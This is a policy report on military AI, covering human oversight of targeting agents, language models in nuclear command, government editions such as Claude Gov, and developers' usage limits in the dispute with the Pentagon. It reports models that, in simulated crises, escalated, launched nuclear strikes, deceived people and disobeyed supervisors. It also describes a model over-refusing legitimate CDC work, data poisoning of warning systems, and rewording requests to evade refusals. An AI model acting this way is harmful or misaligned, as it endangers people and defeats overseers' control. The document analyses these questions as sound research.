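Davidovic sees two options. One is to ban language-model agents from data fusion and battle management in lethal operations. She rejects this as unrealistic because armed forces are already building and buying such agents, though she thinks it's still worth asking whether a ban would be right in principle.

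The other approach is to stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard where it can't have much effect. She would develop better tests, including tests of people and agents working together, and build in rules that no language model interprets. She would also limit how remote human judgment may be from the outcome, depending on why we want that judgment. In her view, a nominal human role is worse than useless because it distracts from measures that might work.

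She is right that a signature can give false comfort. But Richard and colleagues found that many of the tests she wants instead are immature or untried in military settings. A government that acted only on her criticism could remove the human without a working replacement. Her argument also depends partly on how the system is built. If ordinary code halts the agent at a fixed threshold until an officer responds, the language model has nothing to interpret at that point, although it may still have produced the number that the code checks.

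Talbert would keep human judgment and slow the process down where it matters most. He proposes that the person who finds a target shouldn't be the one who authorises the strike. Analysts should record their own view before they see the system's confidence score, and whoever authorises a strike should explain in one sentence why the target meets the criteria. He accepts that these steps take time and staff, and that some would be impractical when a missile is seconds away. Some evidence supports having people record their view first. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites 2021 research in which deciding before seeing an AI system's recommendation reduced over-reliance, although people preferred designs that didn't require it.

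None of those three steps would reveal the missing alibi, because when the agent chooses the evidence, an analyst's first opinion can be no better than that evidence. Talbert's more important proposal is that doctrine should say when a system must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. That would be a new kind of rule for the Pentagon, whose directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover decision-support systems. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, attributes this gap to a flawed presumption that such systems preserve human judgment.

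An armed force could also have analysts regularly examine a random sample of the reports that the agent discarded. This wouldn't protect the commander from a particular omission, but it would show how often the agent leaves out something important, which neither the signature nor the approval rate can show. The analysts would need to be able to do the job without the agent, and if Mitchell and colleagues are right, such analysts will become harder to find the longer the agent is in use.

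## Should language models be kept out of nuclear decisions?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in some form, that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone argues for letting a machine launch them. The disagreement is about the work that comes before the decision, where a language model would be most useful and the promises are vaguest.

### From a warning to a launch

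Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, procedures and equipment through which a state learns of an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its forces. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, list its functions as situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and command execution. The process for a missile attack has roughly six steps. Countries organise them differently, and the table follows American practice.

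| Step | What happens | What a language model could do without deciding anything |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars later track the missiles | Merge sensor reports into a running summary |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the warning is real and who is attacking what | Compare the warning with intelligence on the other side's forces, exercises and statements |
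| Advice | Commanders brief the president on options, most of which planners wrote long before | Shorten or adapt the options and predict the enemy's response |
| Authorisation | The president, who alone can order a launch, chooses and confirms their identity with codes | Answer the president's questions during the conference |
| Transmission | Staff turn the order into a coded message and send it to the forces | Draft messages and look for faults or intruders in the network |
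| Execution | Crews check that the message is genuine and launch | Keep maintenance records and explain checklists |

A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take half that. Detection, assessment and transmission use up much of this time, so a president who wanted to launch before the missiles landed might have ten minutes or less to decide. This short deadline makes a machine that reads faster than any staff attractive, but it also leaves little time to check the machine's work.

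Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. The United States is modernising its whole early-warning network. But recognising a rocket plume is a task for a narrow classifier rather than a language model, and there is no public confirmation that any state has given a language model a part in these six steps.

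A language model could also influence nuclear decisions from outside the nuclear command system. The Pentagon's joint command-and-control strategy, known as JADC2, is meant to connect the sensors and forces of all the services and to use AI to "make sense" of the sensor data. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). A summary written by a model for a conventional headquarters could then reach the officers assessing a nuclear warning, who might not know where it came from.

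### What governments have promised

The broadest promise by nuclear-armed states came in August 2022, when the United States, Britain and France told the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that they would keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association quotes this wording in its factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. Because the promise includes "informing" decisions, it also covers warning and advice. But there is no agreed list of critical actions, and "involvement" might mean only that someone reads an AI system's output.

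An American official, Paul Dean, later asked China and Russia to match these declarations, The News reported. China did so in part in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first such understanding between the two countries, but it does not cover the information used to make that decision.

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. AI should therefore not carry out the president's order without people taking part. The principle does not restrict the use of AI to advise the president before the decision.

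In its May 2026 report to the NPT conference, the Trump administration maintained the broader promise to always keep a human "in the loop", both when staff inform a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons and when they carry it out. The Pentagon defined "in the loop" in 2012 for weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target. That definition is hard to apply to a briefing, which has no target to authorise, and an officer who reads a model's summary aloud might count as being in the loop.

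Russia has been more guarded. In its comments on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI, it called human control an important constraint but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them clearly. Russia's 2026 NPT report stated that it always gives human judgment "a decisive role" in nuclear weapons matters, with strict oversight by its top leaders. These are unofficial machine translations, so individual words may be unreliable. The 2026 statement is not obviously weaker than what Xi agreed to.

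China's November 2025 white paper on arms control says humans must take "ultimate responsibility". India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. The factsheet records no commitment from Israel or North Korea.

None of these statements is a treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice as of July 2026. The five nuclear-armed states that the NPT recognises have sponsored a dialogue between experts and young scholars since 2009, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that it left out AI and nuclear weapons.

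### The General Assembly's resolution

Mexico led an effort to pass a more general measure at the UN. The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of the resolution, demands human control and oversight of the entire NC3 system, including any AI in it. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The preamble warns of "hallucinations", a word normally used for false output from generative models, so the drafters seem to have had language models in mind. The resolution is not binding, and Mexico assured delegates that it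 would create no new mechanism, according to the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They then repeated their own 2022 commitment, which is nearly as broad as the resolution. According to RSIS, Russia thought the debate was premature until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover risks beyond nuclear command, control and communications.

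These states seem to have been unwilling to let non-nuclear states define what control means, which is roughly how Mennesson and Harjani interpret the vote. The vote does not show that these states want machines to make the decision.

Some objections came from countries without nuclear weapons. Switzerland voted in favour but told the UN's First Committee that the text could have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war (*First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). It also thought the preamble might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt regretted that the sponsors had made the text much less ambitious to win over the nuclear powers, who "still elected to turn their back".

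The next opportunity was the NPT review conference in April and May 2026. Several delegations thought the first draft of its outcome document did too little about AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. Negotiators later removed the language on AI, and InDepthNews reported that only Russia had opposed it in earlier drafts. Keeping it would have made little difference, because the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed text, largely because of a dispute between the United States and Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five recognised nuclear powers had worked together to remove more specific disarmament commitments. The General Assembly had already put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of its 2026 session.

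### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024) told five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, to act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers, each for its own imaginary country. Their actions ranged from negotiating trade agreements to launching cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model worked out the consequences. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary of the results, all five models escalated early on, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose severe violence or a nuclear strike.

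That experiment had no human players for comparison, but Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave national security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed. They also did not properly account for differences between opponents. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

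Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve newer models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. The models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to do either, and some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. Better reasoning did not reduce these behaviors. No government proposes to let a model launch nuclear weapons, so the finding has little direct application, but it suggests that an instruction to wait for a human is a poor safeguard on its own and that engineers should make it physically impossible for the model to act.

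Payne's own study is the most elaborate. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each model led one of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the Cold War. One had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a risk-tolerant leader. The seven scenarios included tests of an alliance's credibility, competition for resources, fear of a first strike and threats to the regime's survival.

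In every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne described them in words without numbering them, to test whether the models could work out which were more severe. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more escalatory one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

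The models did not treat nuclear weapons as taboo. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides had credible reputations. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal, though the win rates come from very few games. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of its six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight with a deadline. Payne describes one model as apparently passive until it faced defeat by a deadline, when it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons.

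Later work covers a wider range of scenarios. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, evaluates frontier models on proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

### How far the games carry over to real use

These games can't be used to estimate how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The researchers told the models to act as national leaders, and in Payne's tournament every game had a winner, with 86% ending by knockout. A model may have treated this as a contest and played to win, as a person would in a board game. The models risked nothing, and their training data presumably contains far more fiction and theory about nuclear war than records of leaders who backed away from it.

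Most of these experiments ask a model to choose from a list, and this format can influence the results too. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites research that found language models unreliable at multiple-choice questions and sensitive to irrelevant details of how a prompt is formatted. The selection of actions offered may also have encouraged aggression, as in Drinkall's air-war games. Payne had the models explain themselves, producing about 780,000 words of reasoning, but the reasoning a model writes before it acts may not cause its action.

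The games also leave out the staff who would review a model's advice before it reached a president. Some of them would probably object to a reckless draft, but they would have only minutes, and the advice might look more objective to them than a colleague's opinion. None of the four studies put a model in this supporting role, the one armed forces are most likely to give it. Nor did they ask a model to summarise ambiguous warning data, so they bear more on drafting options than on warning.

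The lack of a reliable tendency towards restraint does carry over from Payne's games. If a model's advice depends so much on whether the scenario has a deadline, testing it in calm conditions will not show how it would behave during an attack. All the models in the games already have successors, which may be more or less cautious, so an armed force would have to test the version it planned to use, under the time pressure it expected. Payne thinks such simulations are valuable for strategic analysis, but only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

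### Does "a human decides" cover a summary?

Suppose satellites detect two heat plumes over waters where a rival's submarines patrol. The radar that should confirm them is down for maintenance. A language model writes the short summary that opens the president's emergency conference. The summary describes the plumes and mentions that the rival put its forces on alert last week, but omits the radar outage. Everyone on the call assumes the radar data doesn't contradict the satellites. The president chooses an option, officers send the order, and crews carry it out.

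| Commitment | What people must control | Would it stop a model from writing the summary or drafting the options? |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | No, provided that a person is involved |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision | No |
| Section 1638, clause on human action | Carrying out the president's decision | No |
| General Assembly, 2025 | The whole NC3 system | No, provided that people control and oversee it |
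| US report, 2026 | Informing and executing, in all cases | No, provided that a human is in the loop |
| Russian report, 2026 | Human judgment plays a decisive role | Probably not |

Even if a human makes the decision, an omission from the summary could lead to nuclear war. The promises still have some value because all of them are hard to reconcile with a machine starting a war by itself. The three that cover information or the whole system also give officials grounds to demand that someone check the summary. But none specifies what that person must be able to see or how long they must have to review it.

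Human staff also leave things out when they prepare a decision, and the general argument about agents that prepare decisions applies to nuclear decisions as it does to conventional targeting. The nuclear case is harder because there is little evidence to learn from. An army that strikes thousands of targets can count its errors afterwards, but nobody has a record of real nuclear attacks with which to test a warning model. Mennesson and Harjani point out that training data and benchmarks for these systems are scarce. Testers have to rely on exercises, and a model that does well in an exercise may still fail in a crisis.

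### A ban on warning and advice, or a second reader?

A narrower rule would keep language models out of live warning, assessment and launch advice, regardless of what a human did afterwards. It would be easier to follow than "human control", since officials can more easily check whether a system contains a language model than whether a general actually exercised judgment. It would also remove the danger of invented or poisoned information from the stage where people have the least time to catch it. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that many experts, including former military officials, have warned that false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch decision.

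The best argument against a ban is that the existing system makes mistakes that a language model might catch. In 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack that was really data from an exercise. In 1995 Russian radar crews took a research rocket launched from Norway for a possible missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice never reached the crews. Language models are good at tasks like searching thousands of messages for an innocent explanation. Agahi likewise thinks AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their earlier view that putting AI into the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks.

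Whether a model would help depends heavily on where in the decision process it is used. Suppose a model checks the warning data once an hour and wrongly reports an attack only once in 100,000 checks, which would be a very low error rate. It would still raise a false alarm about once every eleven years. If the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, and the model never misses one, only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

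Suppose a second check always confirms a real attack and wrongly confirms one false alarm in a hundred. If the two checks fail independently, about 53% of the alarms that pass both would be real. But if the second check relies on the first model's summary, and so wrongly confirms half of the false alarms, only about 2% would be real. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why warning systems compare satellite data with radar data, since satellites and radars tend to fail for different reasons. A language model that merged both streams into one summary could destroy that independence while making the evidence look clearer.

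A possible compromise is to have a model search for innocent explanations on a separate channel, with no power to raise an alarm or alter the original sensor reports. Officers would see its suggestions only after recording their own assessment. Such a model might have found the Norwegian notice in 1995.

The compromise is risky because a model can also dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Mennesson and Harjani warn that an enemy could poison a system's training data so that it ignores particular threats. A state with missile submarines safely at sea can take this risk because it could still retaliate after an attack, but a state that fears losing its whole arsenal in a first strike might not accept a tool that encourages it to wait.

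The case for using models is stronger well before a crisis. Peters (2026) argues in *AI in the nuclear fight?* that AI could help people understand how conflicts escalate, but that responsible states cannot leave the decision on nuclear use to a computer. Planners could use models to challenge old war plans or review records of past false alarms, and they would have weeks to check the results. A ban limited to live warning and advice would still allow these uses, and on present evidence it is the better rule. The possible gain from a faster briefing is small compared with the harm one bad summary could do, and no test can yet show how often a model would write one.

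The boundary would be hard to enforce even domestically. If nuclear command becomes part of a network like JADC2, a ban on models inside nuclear systems would not keep out text that a model wrote elsewhere. Officials would have to label such text and make sure that officers assessing a warning could open the original reports.

Policing it abroad would be harder still. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. No instrument could show a rival whether a language model had helped to write a briefing, so an agreement would rely largely on trust, at least at first. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) nevertheless calls for cooperative agreements that would turn the principle of human launch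 authority into practical safeguards.

A government could ban language models from its own nuclear decisions without waiting for its rivals, because the ban would protect it from its own false alarms even if no other country adopted one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* urges every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new fail-safe review, an internal search for ways its weapons could be used by mistake or without authority. Such a review could trace each line of a president's emergency briefing to its source to find out whether a language model had already written any of it.

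## How do government editions differ from commercial models?

A government edition is a version of a commercial model that a developer supplies to state customers with different safeguards, terms or hosting. Some editions are the ordinary model on a more secure server and should behave much as it does for the public. Others have had extra training and may behave differently.

### What the developers have disclosed

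Anthropic's Claude Gov is the best-documented government edition, partly because the company's lawsuits over its Pentagon contract led both sides to describe it to judges. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these custom models for agencies that work in classified environments "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at handling defence documents, relevant languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data. They can run on top-secret networks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). The product page gives no refusal rates and does not mention weapons, so outsiders can't tell how much less the models refuse, or whether the change extends beyond classified information.

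OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 so that agencies could run ChatGPT in their own Microsoft cloud, which changed the hosting more than the model. OpenAI for Government followed in June 2025, bringing the company's public-sector products together and adding custom models for national security on a limited basis. OpenAI did not explain at the launch how it would customise them. It gave more detail about its later contract for classified work in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which describes a cloud-only arrangement with cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop". The company runs its own "safety stack", roughly the filters and monitoring around the model. It says that it keeps "full discretion" over this stack and is not supplying models with the "guardrails off".

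Google introduced Gemini for Government in August 2025 and promoted it largely on security and price. In April 2026, it signed a classified contract with the Pentagon that, according to 9to5Google, requires the company to help adjust its "safety settings and filters" at the government's request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes the contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. Any adjustments the Pentagon has requested are not public.

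xAI's Grok for Government dates from July 2025. The company offered custom models for national security and cleared engineers to help install them, but did not describe how the models' refusals or filters would differ. That makes Grok the hardest of the four to assess.

### Claude and Claude Gov compared

Court documents allow a much closer comparison for Claude. Most of the details below come from the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The usage terms are those of January 2026.

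| What can change | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ordinary refusals, which can include refusing classified material | Fewer refusals of classified material |
| Filters | Detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | A monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Full list of restrictions | Allows foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection; prohibits lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |
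| Hosting | Ordinary commercial servers | Classified clouds run by contractors and cut off from outside networks |
| Logging | Anthropic's safeguards monitor use | Anthropic can see neither the prompts nor the risk scores |
| Updates | Anthropic decides when to release a new model | The model stays fixed until the Pentagon approves a complete replacement |
| Supplier's staff | Run the service | Work on a deployed model only if the Pentagon gives them access |

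The press report *Anthropic launches new Claude service for military and intelligence use* noted that Anthropic did not confirm how long agencies had been using Claude Gov when it announced the service in June 2025. According to the court, the Pentagon had been using it since March.

Deployed weights do not change by themselves, and Anthropic can't alter them from outside. This bears on the Pentagon's fear, raised in the case, that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. Any drift through an agent's memory would happen inside the Pentagon's own systems.

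### How Anthropic's restrictions worked in practice

Two courts have drawn different conclusions from the evidence about Claude. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no access to a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", which the company could not enforce technically. A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

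Both can be right, because they describe different safeguards. Anthropic can't access a classified network to stop a task. But a refusal it trained into the model's weights remains wherever the model is deployed, and it works without anyone at Anthropic knowing about the request. The majority's examples of built-in limits include restrictions on making biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Which of these refusals Claude Gov keeps is not public.

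The Pentagon's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The incident is good evidence that commercial safeguards can get in the way of legitimate government work, but weak evidence that Claude Gov would do the same. If anything, it supports having a government edition.

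The usage policy caused a different problem. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of their prohibitions. Anthropic denied wanting any approval role and, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, said it had proposed contract language disclaiming one. Even on Michael's account, the call would have been a request for permission under the contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of turning anything on or off. A trained refusal is in one way more rigid, because nobody can waive it by phone. Users might get around it by rewording the request, but removing it reliably would require a new model.

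### What can a supplier see on a classified network?

Suppose an intelligence officer asks Claude Gov to do something that the usage policy prohibits. Anthropic delivered the model months ago, and a contractor installed it on a network with no outside connection. The monitor may give the prompt a high risk score, but the score stays on that network. The officer gets an answer unless the model refuses. Anthropic doesn't find out about the request unless someone on the government's side reports it.

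Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) describes the company's position in similar terms, with "no back door or remote kill switch". Anthropic has an obvious interest in stressing how little it can do, because it is fighting an accusation of sabotage. Michael had argued that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, and Anthropic concedes in the brief that its cleared engineers might get access, though only for the Pentagon's purposes and under its supervision. But by August the government had largely backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a backdoor, which makes the company's account much more credible.

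A usage policy on such a network depends largely on the customer's good faith. A supplier that learns of a breach can complain, go to court or decline to supply its next model. Withholding the next model is probably the most useful option, since Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of release and old ones lose value quickly, but it doesn't affect the copy already in service. Claude stayed on Pentagon systems for months after Hegseth declared its maker a supply-chain risk, and by June the department had completed only about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk.

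Developers' lack of access also limits incident reporting. Dario Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, which is consistent with what the court found about Anthropic's access. A developer can't report an incident under a law such as California's SB 53 if it never hears about it. The Pentagon holds the prompts and the scores, so any useful account of a failure has to start with the Pentagon. A supplier that never sees the failures must also rely on the customer's feedback to fix them in its next model.

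OpenAI claims that its arrangement makes its limits more enforceable, and in principle it does. A company that runs the filters can block requests as well as prohibit them, and cleared employees may notice misuse that an outsider would miss. It is less clear what those employees could do about it, because their clearance doesn't allow them to share secret material with uncleared colleagues, regulators or the press.

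In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute objects to the operational uncertainty that arises when a "mission-critical AI vendor reserves control" over lawful military uses. As a technical complaint, this applies better to OpenAI's arrangement than to Anthropic's, because OpenAI kept control of live filters, whereas Anthropic had a contract and whatever refusals remained in the weights. If an armed force wants its supplier to be able to catch misuse, it has to accept some risk that the supplier's filter will also block a legitimate request, perhaps at a bad moment. To avoid that risk, it must do the monitoring itself.

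### Do published safety tests carry over?

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a major model, a document that reports the model's results on safety and capability tests. The card describes a particular version with particular safeguards, so how much of it applies to a government edition depends on what the developer changed.

If a government edition changes only the hosting, nearly all of the commercial model's test results should apply to it. If the filters change, results for the model without filters still hold, but results for the whole product don't. Suppose a model's training leads it to refuse 90% of dangerous requests, and a filter catches 90% of those it would have answered, so 1% get through. If the customer has the filter set to record requests without blocking them, 10% get through, although the weights are identical. These numbers are invented, but commercial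 Claude and Claude Gov do differ in this way.

When a government edition has had extra training, the commercial model's test results are harder to apply to it. The edition can probably still do most of what the original could, so the original's capability results are a fair guide. Its refusal rates are a poor one, because the developer set out to change them. Training aimed at one behaviour can also affect others, so an evaluator would have to repeat the tests for deception and for resisting correction rather than rely on the old results.

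Anthropic says that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. This is reassuring about the effort put into testing, but the same tests can give different results on a different model, and the company's announcement doesn't include any results. Anthropic also did not test Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, the two uses it insisted on prohibiting.

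Before Claude goes into operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they give it prompts that mimic real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise this evaluation, and only responds to feedback and requests. The results are not public, but for military purposes such tests could be more useful than any system card because the testers know what the users will ask.

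Another problem with Google's contract is that no public reporting identifies who retests the product after officials have its filters changed.

### Should governments get looser safeguards?

The best case for adjusting safeguards in government editions is that their users are vetted. A public chatbot can't tell whether a question about nerve agents comes from a chemist who protects troops against them or from someone who wants to make them, so the developer has good reason to refuse both. On a classified network, every user has passed a background check, and far fewer requests will come from people with bad intentions. The same filter would mostly block legitimate work there. An analyst can hardly use a model that refuses requests because they contain the word "secret", and a refusal during a crisis is also a failure.

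This argument is persuasive for classified networks but gets weaker as an edition spreads beyond them. According to Anthropic's product page, Claude Gov is limited to people in classified environments, but the court's August order describes a 2025 agreement to deliver it to all three branches of the federal government. The order may use one name for two products. Otherwise, a model with fewer refusals was due to reach many people whose work had nothing to do with national security.

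The argument also concerns only the user's intentions, but some limits exist because the model isn't good enough. In a January email to the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposed limits came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Training a model to stop refusing a task doesn't make it better at the task. A government edition could still give an honest officer with every clearance a confident but wrong answer about who is in a building, when the commercial version might have declined to answer.

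Theft of the model's weights is a more speculative worry. Someone who stole an edition with fewer refusals could skip some of the work of removing them. But anyone with moderate skill can already fine-tune an open-weight model to stop refusing, so the extra danger depends mainly on how much more capable the stolen model is than the open ones. The theft of any frontier model's weights would be serious, and the missing refusals would make it only somewhat worse.

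Critics of Google's contract are more concerned about the precedent. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the company's promise to modify filters on request and its lack of a veto "shameful". Another critic told ClearanceJobs that safety would become "a variable dial rather than a fixed standard". Adjustable settings can be reasonable, since a translator and a chemical-weapons inspector may need different ones. But outsiders don't know what the settings are, and a company that has changed them for one government will find it harder to refuse another.

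Much of this secrecy seems unnecessary. A developer could list the safeguards it removes from an edition without revealing anything about an operation, and Anthropic has already partly done so by admitting that Claude Gov refuses less. Evaluators with security clearance could then run the system card's tests on the altered model and report the differences to the legislators who oversee the armed forces, in a closed session if necessary.

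## Do a developer's limits bind its own government's military?

A developer's limits bind its own country's armed forces only if the government accepts them in a contract, and the government is free to buy from someone else. Anthropic never disputed that the government could switch suppliers, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do so while they were negotiating over the company's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides went to court over whether the government could also exclude a company as a security risk for refusing to drop its limits, and in 2026 two federal courts reached opposite conclusions.

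### Usage bans and capability thresholds

Developers set two kinds of limits. Usage policies list what customers may not do with a model, and commercial ones usually ban developing weapons, mass surveillance and hacking. Safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, describe dangerous capabilities to test for, including those related to cyberattacks and the ability to give a person with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon. If a model reaches one of these capability thresholds, the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards and protect the weights more closely, or hold the model back.

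A developer can waive a usage ban for one customer and keep it for everyone else, as Anthropic did when it allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations. The frameworks apply to models sold to armed forces too, in the sense that they address a model's capabilities, and a model that can help to make a pathogen can do so whoever buys it. But they mainly require the developer to keep dangerous help away from criminals, terrorists and thieves, rather than from military customers.

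In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company had the model, and later gave government partners access, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to news reports in the court's record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was already deploying it. A safety framework might delay a model's delivery to an army, but it wouldn't stop the army from using the model to attack a network.

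Trained refusals, such as Claude's refusal to help make weapons of mass destruction, are a harder case. Treaties already forbid the United States to make biological and chemical weapons, so refusing to help with those does not block any lawful Pentagon work. But the United States makes nuclear weapons lawfully, and a model that refused every question about warheads would be of little use to the people who maintain them.

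### How OpenAI and Google relaxed their bans

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then removed the ban on military use. The new policy still told customers not to harm people or to develop or use weapons, so its wording allowed an army to use ChatGPT for logistics but not to design a missile. OpenAI said some national security work fitted its mission, such as its cybersecurity work with DARPA. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril on defences against drones, and in February 2026 it signed its contract for classified work.

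After employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted that list in February 2025. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and Google executive James Manyika argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on national security. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but no longer named any use it would refuse. Fourteen months later, it signed its classified contract with the Pentagon.

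Both companies relaxed their policies well before the Pentagon made "any lawful use" a condition of its contracts. Anthropic had also loosened its terms for national security customers. A company can withdraw a limit it set for itself, and by mid-2025 companies had a financial incentive to do so, because the Pentagon had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

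### From "any lawful use" to the blacklist

Most of what follows comes from facts that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found undisputed. The Pentagon had used Claude for about two years under terms that always banned the two uses. It had also given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In the autumn of 2025 they began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on those two uses.

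On 9 January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy made the "any lawful use" clause standard. The clause lets the customer do anything with the model that the law allows, even if the supplier's ordinary policy forbids it. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged drafts and arguments by email for three months. Amodei defended the ban on using Claude to fight without human involvement by saying he thought it was not yet reliable enough. Anthropic defended the ban on surveillance by arguing that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address".

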